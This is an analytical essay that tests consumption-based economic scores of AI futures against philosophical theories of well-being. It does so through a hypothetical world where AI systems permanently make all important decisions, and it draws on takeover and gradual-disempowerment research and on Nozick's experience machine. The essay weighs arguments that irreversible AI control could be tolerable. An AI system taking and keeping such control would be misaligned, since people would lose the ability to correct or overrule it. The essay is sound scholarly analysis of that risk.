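# The Experience Machine, Objective Goods and the Scoring of AI Futures by Consumption

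## What a consumption-based score counts, and what a good life might consist of

Economists who study advanced AI usually compare possible futures using a consumption-based score, which measures how good an outcome is based only on how much people consume, how many people there are and how long they live. Consumption here means the goods and services people use, from food and housing to medical care and concerts, valued in money. Philosophers study the related question of well-being, which is how good a life is for the person who lives it. Several of their theories allow that a long and wealthy life can go rather poorly for that person. The two bodies of work are relevant to each other if AI could make people very rich while taking the important decisions away from them.

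Two imagined futures illustrate the problem. In World A, people consume twice what they do today. They keep personal control, the power to direct their own lives, and collective control, the power to decide together how to run their society and to change course. In World B, people consume ten times what they do today, but AI systems make all the important decisions and always will. Population size and lifespan are the same in both worlds, and nobody in World B is hungry or in danger.

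The question here is only which world is better for the people in it, not which is fairer or which anyone has the right to build.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a small model that shows how such a score works. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he used it to ask how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in 2024.

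In the simplest form of the model, a planner chooses the number of years, T, to run an advanced AI. Running it makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year carries a risk δ that it kills everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT).

To choose, the planner has to put consumption and survival on one scale. Jones does this with flow utility, u(c), which is the well-being the model assigns to one person for one year at consumption c, with death set at zero. Total welfare is N·u(c)/ρ, where N is the number of people and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. A fuller version of the model also includes ordinary deaths, which AI might make rarer, so longer lives raise the total too. No other fact about people's lives enters the sum. The function itself is:

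u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

The symbol γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, about 0.69, however rich people already are. When γ = 2, every doubling halves the remaining distance to a ceiling on utility, the constant ū (u-bar), so the first doubling from today's level adds as much as all later growth combined.

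The constant ū is also needed to score life above death. With γ = 2, the rest of the formula is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Death is scored as zero, so without ū the model would imply that everyone is better off dead. Jones sets the size of ū using what people pay to reduce their risk of death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying values their life, in this limited sense, at $10 million. American estimates are around that figure for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

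To find ū, we can set today's consumption at 1. Marginal utility at that point is 1 for every γ (u′(1) = 1), so "six years of consumption" translates directly into u(1) = 6. Under log utility, log 1 is zero, so ū is 6. Under γ = 2, the formula gives ū − 1 = 6, so ū is 7.

Jones's planner should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly extinction risk. Jones illustrates this with growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, and says these numbers are made up. Under log utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity faces a one in three chance of extinction over that period. Under γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, the planner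 never switches the AI on in either case.

The gap widens if AI could deliver infinite consumption at once. Log utility then justifies any risk short of certain extinction, an implication that Jones finds unappealing. With γ = 2, the acceptable risk is about 7 percent, because even infinite consumption can only raise utility to a fixed ceiling. The acceptable risk rises to about 30 percent if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, because longer life isn't subject to the diminishing returns that apply to consumption.

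Jones built this model to study extinction. He offers it as a way to see which economic forces matter, and he lists considerations it omits, such as spending on AI safety. Ranking two worlds in which everyone survives goes beyond that purpose, so a bad ranking would not by itself undermine his conclusions about extinction. But u(c) can still be used to rank such worlds, and the resulting ranking is worth examining.

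### The two worlds scored

World A and World B have the same population and length of life, so their scores can differ only if u(c) differs. Jones also reports results for γ = 3, where the same calibration gives a ū of 6.5.

| | ū | Today (c = 1) | World A (c = 2) | World B (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 6 | 6 | 6.69 | 8.30 |
| γ = 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| γ = 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.375 | 6.495 |

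World B scores higher in every row, and would for any other γ, because u(c) always rises with consumption and nothing else in the formula differs between the worlds. The choice of γ affects only the margin, which is 1.61 under log utility and 0.4 under γ = 2.

A margin of 0.4 is large enough for Jones's planner to accept a considerable risk of extinction. Suppose the planner can have World A for certain, or can try for World B at some risk of extinction. The gamble is worth taking as long as the chance of survival multiplied by World B's score exceeds World A's score. Even under γ = 2, the cautious setting, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 5.8 percent, or about one in seventeen, to move people from a society they run themselves to a richer one they do not run. Under log utility, the planner would accept a risk of up to 19 percent.

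One point in the score's favour is that it gives more weight to gains in consumption for poorer people. The table describes an American with average consumption. For someone with half the average, World A means a consumption level of 1 and World B a level of 5. With γ = 2 the scores are 6 and 6.8, so World B's lead is twice what it is for the average American. Jones similarly observes that people in poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, would reasonably accept bigger gambles for higher living standards. People who find World B obviously worse may be imagining it from a comfortable position.

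### Newer models

Later work has mostly kept the same kind of score. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the same utility function with a curvature of 2, again values a life at $10 million, and includes death as the only bad outcome. Across millions of simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged about 8 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations.

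Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks machines cannot yet do will delay the large gains in growth. In the slides for a talk of the same title (2026), Jones discusses life in a very rich economy, chiefly in terms of redistributing income and finding meaningful work. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question about how people could retain power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. The question appears under existential risk, next to engineered viruses. He does not discuss a future in which people lose that power and live comfortably from then on.

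*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025), comes much closer to comparing World A with World B. It models an irreversible AI takeover, after which AI makes the key decisions and people cannot interfere. Growiec and Prettner expect growth of about 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and perhaps 20 to 30 percent with one, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. At those rates, people would need about forty years to reach World A's level of consumption if they kept control, and under twelve to reach World B's if they handed it over. If Growiec and Prettner are right about growth, people could actually face the choice between the two worlds.

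Their utility function differs from Jones's only in that it has no ū and sets utility at zero both for the dead and for people at bare subsistence. In the best case, which they call "cornucopia", the AI's goals match long-run human flourishing and adapt properly as new information comes in. In their analysis, cornucopia is always strictly better than no takeover, because the utility function is the same in both cases, growth is faster under cornucopia, and there is no added risk.

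Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and Prettner count disempowerment as doom, alongside extinction, when it comes from an AI with the wrong goals or with goals that cannot adapt. They also list loss of agency and purpose among the side effects of growth that might build up into a catastrophe, and they describe GDP per capita and reported life satisfaction as imperfect proxies for flourishing. But their welfare calculations give doom a value of zero and cornucopia the full value of its consumption. People who have permanently lost control therefore score the same as either the dead or equally rich people who kept control, depending on the AI's goals. Neither extreme seems likely to be right for World B.

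In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) scores futures for people now alive by their expected years of life, not their consumption. Some versions also weight those years by quality of life. He assumes 40 remaining years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. On those numbers, launching it raises life expectancy unless the chance of immediate universal death exceeds about 97 percent. A quality weight could in principle be lower for people who have lost control of their lives, but Bostrom gives life after a successful launch a higher weight than life today. Lives in World A and World B are equally long, so only the quality weight could make their scores differ.

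### Four theories of what makes a life go well

Whether any of these scores is right depends on what it is supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, and separates it from moral and aesthetic value. Giving money to charity may be admirable, but that doesn't settle whether it makes the giver's own life go better. Similarly, someone who thinks World B is undignified, or a betrayal of earlier generations, still has to ask whether it is worse for the people who live there.

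Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. On this view, a hot bath after a cold day's work improves a life by exactly as much as it feels good. Pleasure is understood broadly, and includes absorption in a novel or relief at good news. In the simplest version, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration. The theory is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it in any way.

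Preference-satisfaction theory, also called desire theory, holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they feel anything as a result. If a retired teacher very much wants her old pupils to have kept up their reading, and they have, her life has gone better in that respect, even if she never finds out. Some desire theorists would disagree, because they count only desires about a person's own life, though a teacher might well regard her pupils' reading as part of hers.

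According to objective-list theory, certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. A widower might prefer to be left alone, yet over the years become friends with a neighbour who keeps visiting. If friendship is on the list, he is better off for it, even on days when he would deny it. Many people find this plausible for the widower but much less plausible for a contented hermit, and the theory's critics tend to focus on cases like the hermit's.

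Perfectionism is the theory that a life goes well through developing and using characteristic human abilities, such as reasoning, making things and acting on plans. Suppose one cyclist works out how to repair a broken gear and another pays a shop to do it. Both ride home on a working bicycle, but only the first has exercised a skill, which a perfectionist counts as a gain in well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats accounts in this Aristotelian tradition as a version of objective-list theory. This section discusses perfectionism separately because it explains why the goods on its list are good, and because making decisions is plausibly one of these abilities.

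### Why economists use consumption anyway

Consumption does not appear in any of these four definitions. Hardly anyone, economists included, thinks that using up goods makes a life go well. Economists use consumption as a stand-in for how well people's lives go, and they have respectable reasons for doing so.

One reason to use consumption is that it can be measured. Statistical offices record what households spend, and prices provide a common unit for adding a loaf of bread to a train ticket. Friendship and self-direction have no comparable unit, and a modeller who invented one would have to defend it to readers with different views of the good life. Using consumption lets economists avoid that argument, because people decide for themselves what to buy and the score counts only how much they were able to consume.

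A consumption-based score is closely related to preference-satisfaction theory. If prices stay the same and a person's budget grows, they can buy everything they bought before and have something left over. If they choose a different basket, they presumably want it more. Higher consumption is then good evidence that they are getting more of what they want, provided that what they want is for sale. The calibration of ū also relies on preferences, because it comes from what people will give up for a lower risk of death. The other theories can use the score too, though more loosely, since money buys pleasant evenings, train fares to see friends, and cello lessons.

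All of this assumes that the things money cannot buy stay roughly as they were or improve along with consumption. That may be a tolerable assumption when comparing two slightly different growth rates in the same country, but World B is defined so that it fails. Some people there might gladly give up four fifths of their consumption, going from ten times today's level to twice, to live as people do in World A. They cannot make that exchange, because the AI systems control the decisions permanently and people cannot buy that control back at any price. Consumption data therefore does not reflect this preference, however strong it is.

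### The objection in short

Under γ = 2, World B would still score 6.9 if its people regained control and kept all their wealth, and World A would still score 6.5 if its people lost control and kept theirs. A consumption-based score thus gives control no value except through its effects on consumption, population and length of life. This is because the formula has no term for control, and no economist has argued that control's value beyond those effects is zero. If control makes any further difference to how well people's lives go, the score is wrong about both changes, and it may also be wrong to put World B above World A.

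The calibration makes the problem worse. Jones fits ū to the choices of present-day Americans, who mostly decide for themselves where to live, what work to look for and whom to vote for. When they pay to avoid dying, they pay to keep a life with that control, so the figure of six presumably includes its value to them, along with everything else that makes them want to go on living. Using the same ū for World B credits its inhabitants with the value of a kind of life they no longer have.

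This does not yet show that World A is better. The loss of control still has to outweigh World B's lead, though a lead of 0.4 is much easier to outweigh than one of 1.61. Some theories of well-being may also accept the zero, or something close to it. A hedonist would not object to World B if people there feel at least as good as people in World A. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they could want while they float in a tank, is meant to discredit this view. A preference-satisfaction theorist would not object either if the inhabitants do not mind who decides, and after a generation or two they may well not mind.

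## Which kinds of control people have lost

Whether World B is worse than its score suggests depends on what kind of control its people have lost. "Loss of control" can describe anything from a pensioner letting her daughter manage her bank account to a country under foreign occupation. An economist who wanted to subtract the loss from flow utility would need a different number for each.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that even authors who discuss the subject at length tend not to say what control is. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a man whose family has arranged a comfortable career for him may reach every goal in it and still lack control, because he set none of them. The paper adds that control depends on who holds it and at what level, so someone can lose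 control over where to live while still choosing what to have for dinner.

### Personal control, collective control and the power to reverse

People can have personal control without collective control, and the reverse. A doctor in a well-run autocracy may choose her own husband, city and specialism while having no say in the government. In a strict commune, members may vote on everything, but the majority may assign them their jobs.

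The power to reverse an arrangement later is separate from both. A man who hands his savings to a fund manager gives up day-to-day control, but he can dismiss the manager next week. If he signs the money away for life, he loses that power too, even if the manager makes the same investments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could ruin civilisation, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. Dependence on AI and temporary delegation do not meet that standard. People might lose those means while keeping formal authority, as a parliament would if it kept voting after its votes had stopped changing anything.

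The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, divides the territory by the kind of power people would lose if AI systems seized it:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, meaning power to make them do things they would not otherwise do.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, for instance by finding food and shelter or forming friendships.
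- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales mostly leaves open how bad each of these would be, and even whether some cases might be desirable. He also shows that humanity could lose control at one level and keep it at another. In one of his scenarios, people run a flourishing Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humans would have no influence over most of the galaxy, but a person's life on Earth might be much as it is now. He does not settle whether to call this disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate that question from whether the outcome would be bad.

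### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Bales assumes that AI systems actively seize power. Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower way for people to lose control, without any seizure. They observe that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these systems could not run without human participation. Employers need workers, and governments need people who pay taxes. If AI can do what people do more cheaply, people lose the protection that came from being needed.

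Firms replace workers with AI, and those that refuse lose out to competitors. Governments then depend on taxing AI profits instead of wages, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens. Politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass and later let the systems draft and interpret them, so the law may end up suited more to machines than to human understanding. AI systems also produce more of the art and provide more of the companionship that shape what people think.

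Each change makes the others harder to resist. Voters might want the state to protect their jobs, but the companies replacing them can use their growing wealth to influence both the state and the voters. All of this could happen without an AI that wants power, and many of the steps would look reasonable to the people taking them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from an absolute kind, in which people struggle to keep even basic freedom and dignity. World B is a case of the relative kind in which people stay comfortable permanently. Kulveit and colleagues do not expect such comfort to last, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources, and they think the process could plausibly end in extinction. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin (2025) that there might be a long period in which people enjoy something like luxury apartments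 while the machine economy grows around them. In his account, the frightening phase comes later, when land or energy runs short and people have to compete for it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay written in reply, doubts that events would go this way. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and their spending would keep culture roughly to human tastes. It also argues that once engineers can make AI systems do what people intend, all the power is much more likely to end up with a few people than to be lost by everyone. These arguments affect how probable World B is, but not how good it would be. They also affect who would have lost control. Under a handful of human rulers, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, since humans would still make the decisions. But nearly everyone would have lost collective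 control, because it belongs to people together.

### What people in World B keep

People in World B have friends who are real people and who like them. Their beliefs about the world are true, including their beliefs about who runs it. They decide what to cook, whom to visit and when to go to bed, but AI systems decide larger matters, such as where each person lives, what they train for and what laws they live under. The systems make these decisions kindly and competently, but nobody can ever take back control of them.

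| | Today and World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily choices | The person | The person |
| Large choices in a person's own life | The person, within the limits of money and law | AI systems |
| How society is run | People together, though unequally | AI systems |
| Reversing the arrangement | Possible, if often slow | Impossible |

Whether people have lost even personal control depends on the definition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, looks at whether people see the world accurately, make value judgements that are really their own and act in line with them. It assesses outcomes rather than capacities, so losing a skill counts only if the skill is needed for one of those things. If the AI systems in World B send each person to the city and the training that the person's own values would have favoured, little may be wrong by this standard. But people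 have still lost a great deal of control under the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, because they no longer set the goals that matter most in their lives.

If World B is worse than World A, it has to be worse for contented, well-informed people with good friends. Stories about comfortable people under machine rule often add loneliness, a drugged stupor or a reassuring lie. Adding these to World B would be a mistake, because almost every theory of well-being would count them against it. Hedonists would object to the loneliness, and preference-satisfaction theorists would point out that most people want not to be deceived. The objection to the consumption-based score would then succeed too easily, for reasons that have little to do with control.

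### The nurse and the aristocrat

The case against World B looks weakest on collective control, because hardly anyone has a noticeable share of it today. A nurse might vote in every election for fifty years without ever casting a deciding vote. If power over humanity's future were shared equally, she would hold about one eight-billionth of it. If AI systems replaced the government and ran the country slightly better, but left decisions about her job, house and marriage to her, it would be hard to point to a day in her life that went worse. For most of history, as Wiblin notes, ordinary people had almost no control over their governments, and presumably some of them had good lives.

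If this is right, a consumption-based score is roughly correct in giving collective control no value of its own. The loss of personal control would be the only remaining reason to score World B lower.

A historical comparison seems to support the objection. In a comment under Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost influence as a class but did not necessarily live worse as individuals, because the economy was growing and others could gain without taking from them. Barnett thinks people could likewise live well on property and investments in a society where AI systems hold most of the power, much as retirees live without wages now. (How it feels to depend on others for an income is a question for the hedonist.) He also argues that everyone else gained from the aristocracy's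 decline, and that AI systems may deserve moral consideration themselves. These last two points concern whether the change is good overall, rather than for the people who lose power.

The evidence on how aristocrats fared is mixed. As Duvenaud understands it, the English aristocracy ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Researchers writing in The Conversation analysed the probate records of British peers from 1858 to 2018. Mean wealth fell steeply, from a high of over £20 million in today's money early in the twentieth century to about £5 million, though a family with £5 million is still well off.

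British peers may also be a favourable sample. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* had used the same comparison to reach a gloomier conclusion, and its readers argued about which aristocrats to count. Some pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still rich on average. Others brought up the French royal family and the Qing dynasty, and one noted that British peers were a tiny part of Europe's old landowning class.

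Even the lucky peers are a poor guide to World B, because they lost only some of their power. A duke's grandson in 1950 could still choose an occupation, vote and stand for Parliament. His family had gone from ruling the country to sharing power with everyone else, whereas people in World B have no share at all. The comparison shows that a large loss of relative power need not ruin anyone's life, but it doesn't show that losing all power is harmless. Ian Turner, replying to Barnett, doubted that people could even rely on the law to protect their property, since losing power would presumably include losing power over the courts and the use of force.

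### What collective control is worth to one person

The nurse's vote never decides an election, but she could lose more than influence. If one singer in a choir of two hundred stayed at home, the audience would hear the same music, but she would not have sung it. Taking part in governing a society may be valuable in a similar way, as something people do together. Bales mentions a related idea, "power-with", the ability to act with others for shared ends. If shared control is a good of this kind, losing it directly lowers well-being, and the nurse's life is worse in World B even if the AI systems never make a mistake.

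The loss is probably real but modest for most people, though its size is hard to judge. The choir comparison suits campaigners, local councillors and people who argue about politics at dinner, but not someone who has never voted and doesn't care to. World B may still have choirs and football clubs that people run themselves, and these would supply some of the same good.

Collective control also protects personal control. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated people well because the states needed them. If people can't vote a government out and nobody needs their labour, they keep their remaining choices only as long as the AI systems allow it. This is mainly an argument about risk, so it doesn't lower the score of World B, where people by definition stay comfortable and keep their daily choices. But it does lower the value of trying to reach World B, because nobody today could be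 guaranteed that outcome.

Some philosophers think that being at another's mercy is itself a loss. In the republican theory of freedom associated with Philip Pettit, a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does. Bales cites Robert Sparrow, who applies the idea to AI and concludes that a friendly but all-powerful system would still be our master. Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that domination by a friendly system might not be so bad. Unfreedom is different from low well-being, so a republican could accept that the contented subject of a kind master has a good life and still condemn the relationship. Lowering World B's score on these grounds would take a further argument that being at someone's mercy is in itself bad for the person.

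### What permanence adds

People in World A can change a bad policy, but nobody in World B can correct a mistake that the AI systems don't recognise as one. This too is an argument about risk, and the model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much risk would cancel World B's lead over World A. With γ = 2, life at half of today's consumption scores 5. A 21 percent chance that an attempt to reach World B would instead leave people permanently at that level would be enough to cancel the lead. Under log utility, it would take a 54 percent chance. For a failure as bad as extinction, the figures are the 5.8 and 19 percent given earlier.

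*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to well-designed AI could also be a grave mistake. Handing them over might even increase people's effective control, if the systems are better at achieving what people want. This is a good argument for delegating but a weaker one for delegating irrevocably, because a society that could dismiss its AI systems and chose not to would get the same good decisions. The remaining argument for permanence is that people might dismiss the systems for foolish reasons, which is a real danger that anyone who values the power to reverse the delegation has to accept.

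To see whether the power to take back control has any value apart from reducing risk, we can imagine a version of World B in which people always have that power but never use it. Their days would go the same as in the original. Similarly, a happy couple in a country without divorce might live the same days as a happy couple who could separate whenever they liked. Perhaps staying together means more when leaving is possible, but the difference seems slight if both couples are content. Making the loss of control permanent therefore seems to create a serious risk but, in itself, to reduce well-being only slightly.

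### Whether any reward could compensate

Some writers would reject this kind of weighing altogether. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. He defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life without external control, so his subject is mainly personal control. In the future he imagines, as in World B, AI acts in people's best interests. He compares that future to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a judge gives a guardian power over someone's money and life choices.

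His main support for the claim is the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South said that enslaved people were happy, and that food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. Krook answers that people in captivity cannot be truly happy, and he cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. But Douglass was correcting a falsehood. Slaveholders beat people and sold their children, and the victims were miserable. His testimony is a reason to distrust claims that people without freedom are content, but it is not evidence of how well life goes for people who have lost autonomy and really are content, as in World B. The future Krook describes has a similar problem, because its people are also detached from one another and vulnerable to manipulation. Without those features, it is less obvious how much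 harm would remain.

Taken literally, the claim that nothing can compensate for a loss of autonomy also rules out sensible trades. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Someone who gives up driving for that reason loses a little control and gains a lot of safety. Krook worries about where such trades lead and imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party in the rain. The claim may therefore hold only for a total loss of autonomy.

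It is hard to believe that nothing could make up for lost autonomy. Suppose people in World A ran their own lives but died at 35 of diseases that the AI systems in World B could cure. On that view, World A would still be better for the people in it. Many objective-list theorists count autonomy as good in itself, but they don't have to think it outweighs everything else.

A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. With γ = 2, flow utility stays below 7 however much people consume, and World A already scores 6.5. If losing control lowers the value of each year by at least 0.5, about a twelfth of what a year of life is worth today, then extra consumption alone cannot lift World B above World A, though longer lives could.

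## Testing the score with Nozick's machines

If losing control makes life in World B worse, it does so without making anyone poorer, and perhaps without making anyone feel worse. The best-known argument that a life can go worse in this way comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a series of machines, each supplying something the previous one lacked, and asked whether anything would still be missing. His result machine is less famous than his experience machine but closer to World B.

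### The three machines

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience she wants. She thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend, and doesn't know that she is floating in a tank with electrodes on her brain. She picks her experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next batch. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

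Nozick assumes that we would refuse, and he offers three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them. A climber may want the experience of reaching the summit only because she wants to climb the mountain. Second, people want to be a certain kind of person. Nozick calls someone who has floated in the tank for years an "indeterminate blob", because there is no fact about whether such a person is brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine confines people to a man-made reality, no deeper than what other people can construct, and many people want contact with something deeper. Nozick thinks this explains why arguments about psychoactive drugs become so intense, since some people see the drugs as small experience machines and others as a way to reach the deeper reality.

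If the only problem is that the person in the tank has no character, another device could fix it. Nozick's transformation machine turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, as long as they remain themselves. A timid man could use it to become brave. Nozick says that surely nobody would do this and then plug into the experience machine. If he is right, something matters besides people's experiences and their characters.

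Perhaps people also want to make a difference to the world. The result machine produces any result in the real world that its user would have produced, and adds the user's contribution to any joint activity. A novelist who uses it gets the book she would have written, in real shops, with real readers. Nozick doesn't say whether anyone should use it. He says the most disturbing thing about these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that perhaps people want to live their lives actively, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

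### The 1989 version

Nozick returned to the experience machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) and closed several loopholes. The 1974 text asks about plugging in for life, but with breaks every two years that give the person some say over what comes next. A reader might also refuse only because these breaks sound depressing, a problem that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses. In the later version, people enter for the rest of their lives and forget that they did so. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines to everyone. An optional random device adds some uncertainty to life inside.

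Nozick also asks a more exact question, whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tie for best, as it should if only feelings count. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, stresses that calling a life "not the best" is a much weaker claim than calling it "bad". Her students often say that a homeless orphan with little hope of a better life might do well to plug in. They may be right, and people who agree with them can still reject hedonism.

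Nozick then imagines that one machine gives everybody the same illusion, with each person's part fitted to the rest. He finds this less objectionable but still objectionable, so loneliness can't be the only problem. He also remarks that a person in the machine would seem to make no choices, and certainly no free ones, and that people want their free choices to be real too. This is the clearest sign in either text that he thinks control matters. But whether a person in the machine makes choices depends on how it works. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, points out that it could present a person with apparent options and let her pick among them, instead of playing her life like a video tape. She would then be choosing, in some sense, inside an illusion.

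### From refusing the machine to a claim about well-being

Suppose that most people would refuse. Hawkins sets out the argument that Nozick's readers usually have in mind:

1. If only experiences make a life go well, most people will want to plug in.
2. Most people do not want to plug in.
3. So experiences are not all that makes a life go well.

The first premise is doubtful, because people want many things besides their own good. Nozick tries to rule out one such motive, the wish to help others, by letting everyone plug in. Hawkins mentions a motive that is harder to rule out, the wish to know what becomes of the people she loves. She would refuse for that reason whether or not knowing was good for her. If most people refuse for reasons like hers, they are choosing something other than their own well-being, and hedonism could still be true. We would already need a theory of well-being to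 separate the self-interested refusals from the rest.

In another deductive version, contact with reality must be good for people because most reasonable people value it for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this jumps from what people value to what is valuable. Most people value wealth too, but it doesn't follow that a monk who is indifferent to it is mistaken.

The encyclopedia's preferred reading of the argument is as an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. Many people care about contact with reality for its own sake, even when the alternative is a lifetime of bliss. One explanation is that contact with reality is good for them. The strength of the inference depends on how much better this explanation is than its rivals, which include fear of the equipment and attachment to the life one already has. Surveys of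 people's reactions provide evidence about how plausible these rivals are.

Nozick himself did not want to argue from people's desires. In 1989 he wrote that connection with reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. Bramble therefore drops the choice and restates the objection as a direct judgement about well-being. In his version, hedonism is false because it implies that plugging in would be best for a person, and it would not be. Imagining the choice only helps to bring that judgement to mind. Nozick also does this by asking what we would wish for our children. Few parents would want a child to have a happy life full of admirers who snicker behind her back, even if she never found out.

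Not everyone finds this argument in Nozick. Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, compares the passage to a Rorschach test in which different readers see different arguments. According to Bramble, Feldman also points out that Nozick never mentions well-being in the 1974 text and writes only about what "matters to us". That is a fair point about the 1974 text, but in 1989 Nozick asks directly about the best life.

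Bramble's version is logically valid, so a hedonist has to reject one of its premises. Most who resist the argument doubt the judgement that plugging in would not be best. They suspect that this judgement reflects something other than well-being, such as a sense that life in a tank is ugly, pointless or unfair to one's friends.

### Two lives that feel the same

Some of these suspicions disappear if nobody in the example has to choose. Hawkins adapts a comparison from the British philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly has a wonderful life in the real world and dies at 100. Her twin Polly spends the same hundred years in an experience machine, where every moment feels exactly as it does for Molly. Polly dies content and never learns the truth. The machine can no longer break down, because both lives are over, and neither twin had to abandon a life she had already begun.

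A hedonist has to say that the twins' lives were equally good. If Molly's was better, no score based on feelings alone can be right, because any such score gives both twins the same number.

In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2015) argues that this is the best way to use Nozick's idea. In Weijers and Nicholls's (2018) version, nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine, so that no one else's loss can influence the judgement. Lin concludes that the comparison gives some reason to reject hedonism but does not settle the matter.

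The philosopher Shelly Kagan offers a similar comparison without a machine. Two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving firms and the respect of their community. One was right, but the other's wife was having an affair, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had stolen so much that the firm was about to go bankrupt. The two men had the same experiences, yet it is hard to believe that their lives went equally well.

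Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, thinks the comparison is unfair. The undeceived man has everything the deceived man has, and he also knows the truth. Anyone less than completely certain that only experiences matter should therefore pick his life, in case truth matters too. The same kind of comparison works against other theories. Even someone who firmly believes that only truth, beauty and friendship make a life go well should choose a cheerful life over a miserable one with just as much of all three, in case happiness matters too.

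Weijers prefers cases that make people trade one good against another. In his example, Jenny and Fred are married atheists who love discussing arguments against religion. Fred secretly becomes religious, keeps up the discussions for Jenny's sake, and becomes a more attentive husband. Jenny never finds out, and is happier than she would have been otherwise. It is much less obvious here that she would have been better off with the truth and a less attentive husband.

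A very small bonus can reverse a cautious choice. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that only happiness counts, and gives the other 5 percent to a theory on which a deception like Fred's takes away a tenth of a life's value. The deception then lowers the life's expected value by half a percent, so Jenny's life has the higher expected value if it is more than about half a percent happier.

Weijers's objection is strongest when people are asked which life to choose. Lin instead asks whether one person has more well-being than the other. Someone who is 95 percent sure of hedonism should choose Molly's life if offered both, but should still say that the twins' lives were probably equal. Caution alone therefore doesn't explain a confident judgment that Molly's life was better. But people may not separate the two questions when they consult their reactions.

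Bramble accepts that plugging in would not be best, but finds it considerably more plausible that two lives that feel identical from birth to death are equally good. He thinks Nozick's point is clearer when someone leaves a real life halfway through. The same difference could arise in World B. A woman of forty who loses the power to direct her life has to give up plans she has already made, while her granddaughter may never form any. If the loss is worse for the older woman, a single figure for everyone in World B will be wrong for at least one of them.

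People who agree that Polly's life was worse may disagree about why. Hawkins distinguishes two explanations. It may be bad for Polly to be ignorant of the truth about her life, or it may be bad for her that the facts are not as she wants them to be, since she wanted to see Japan and never went. The retired teacher never hears that her old pupils kept up their reading, so their reading makes her better off if the facts matter, but not if only knowledge does. Many theories give some weight to both facts and knowledge.

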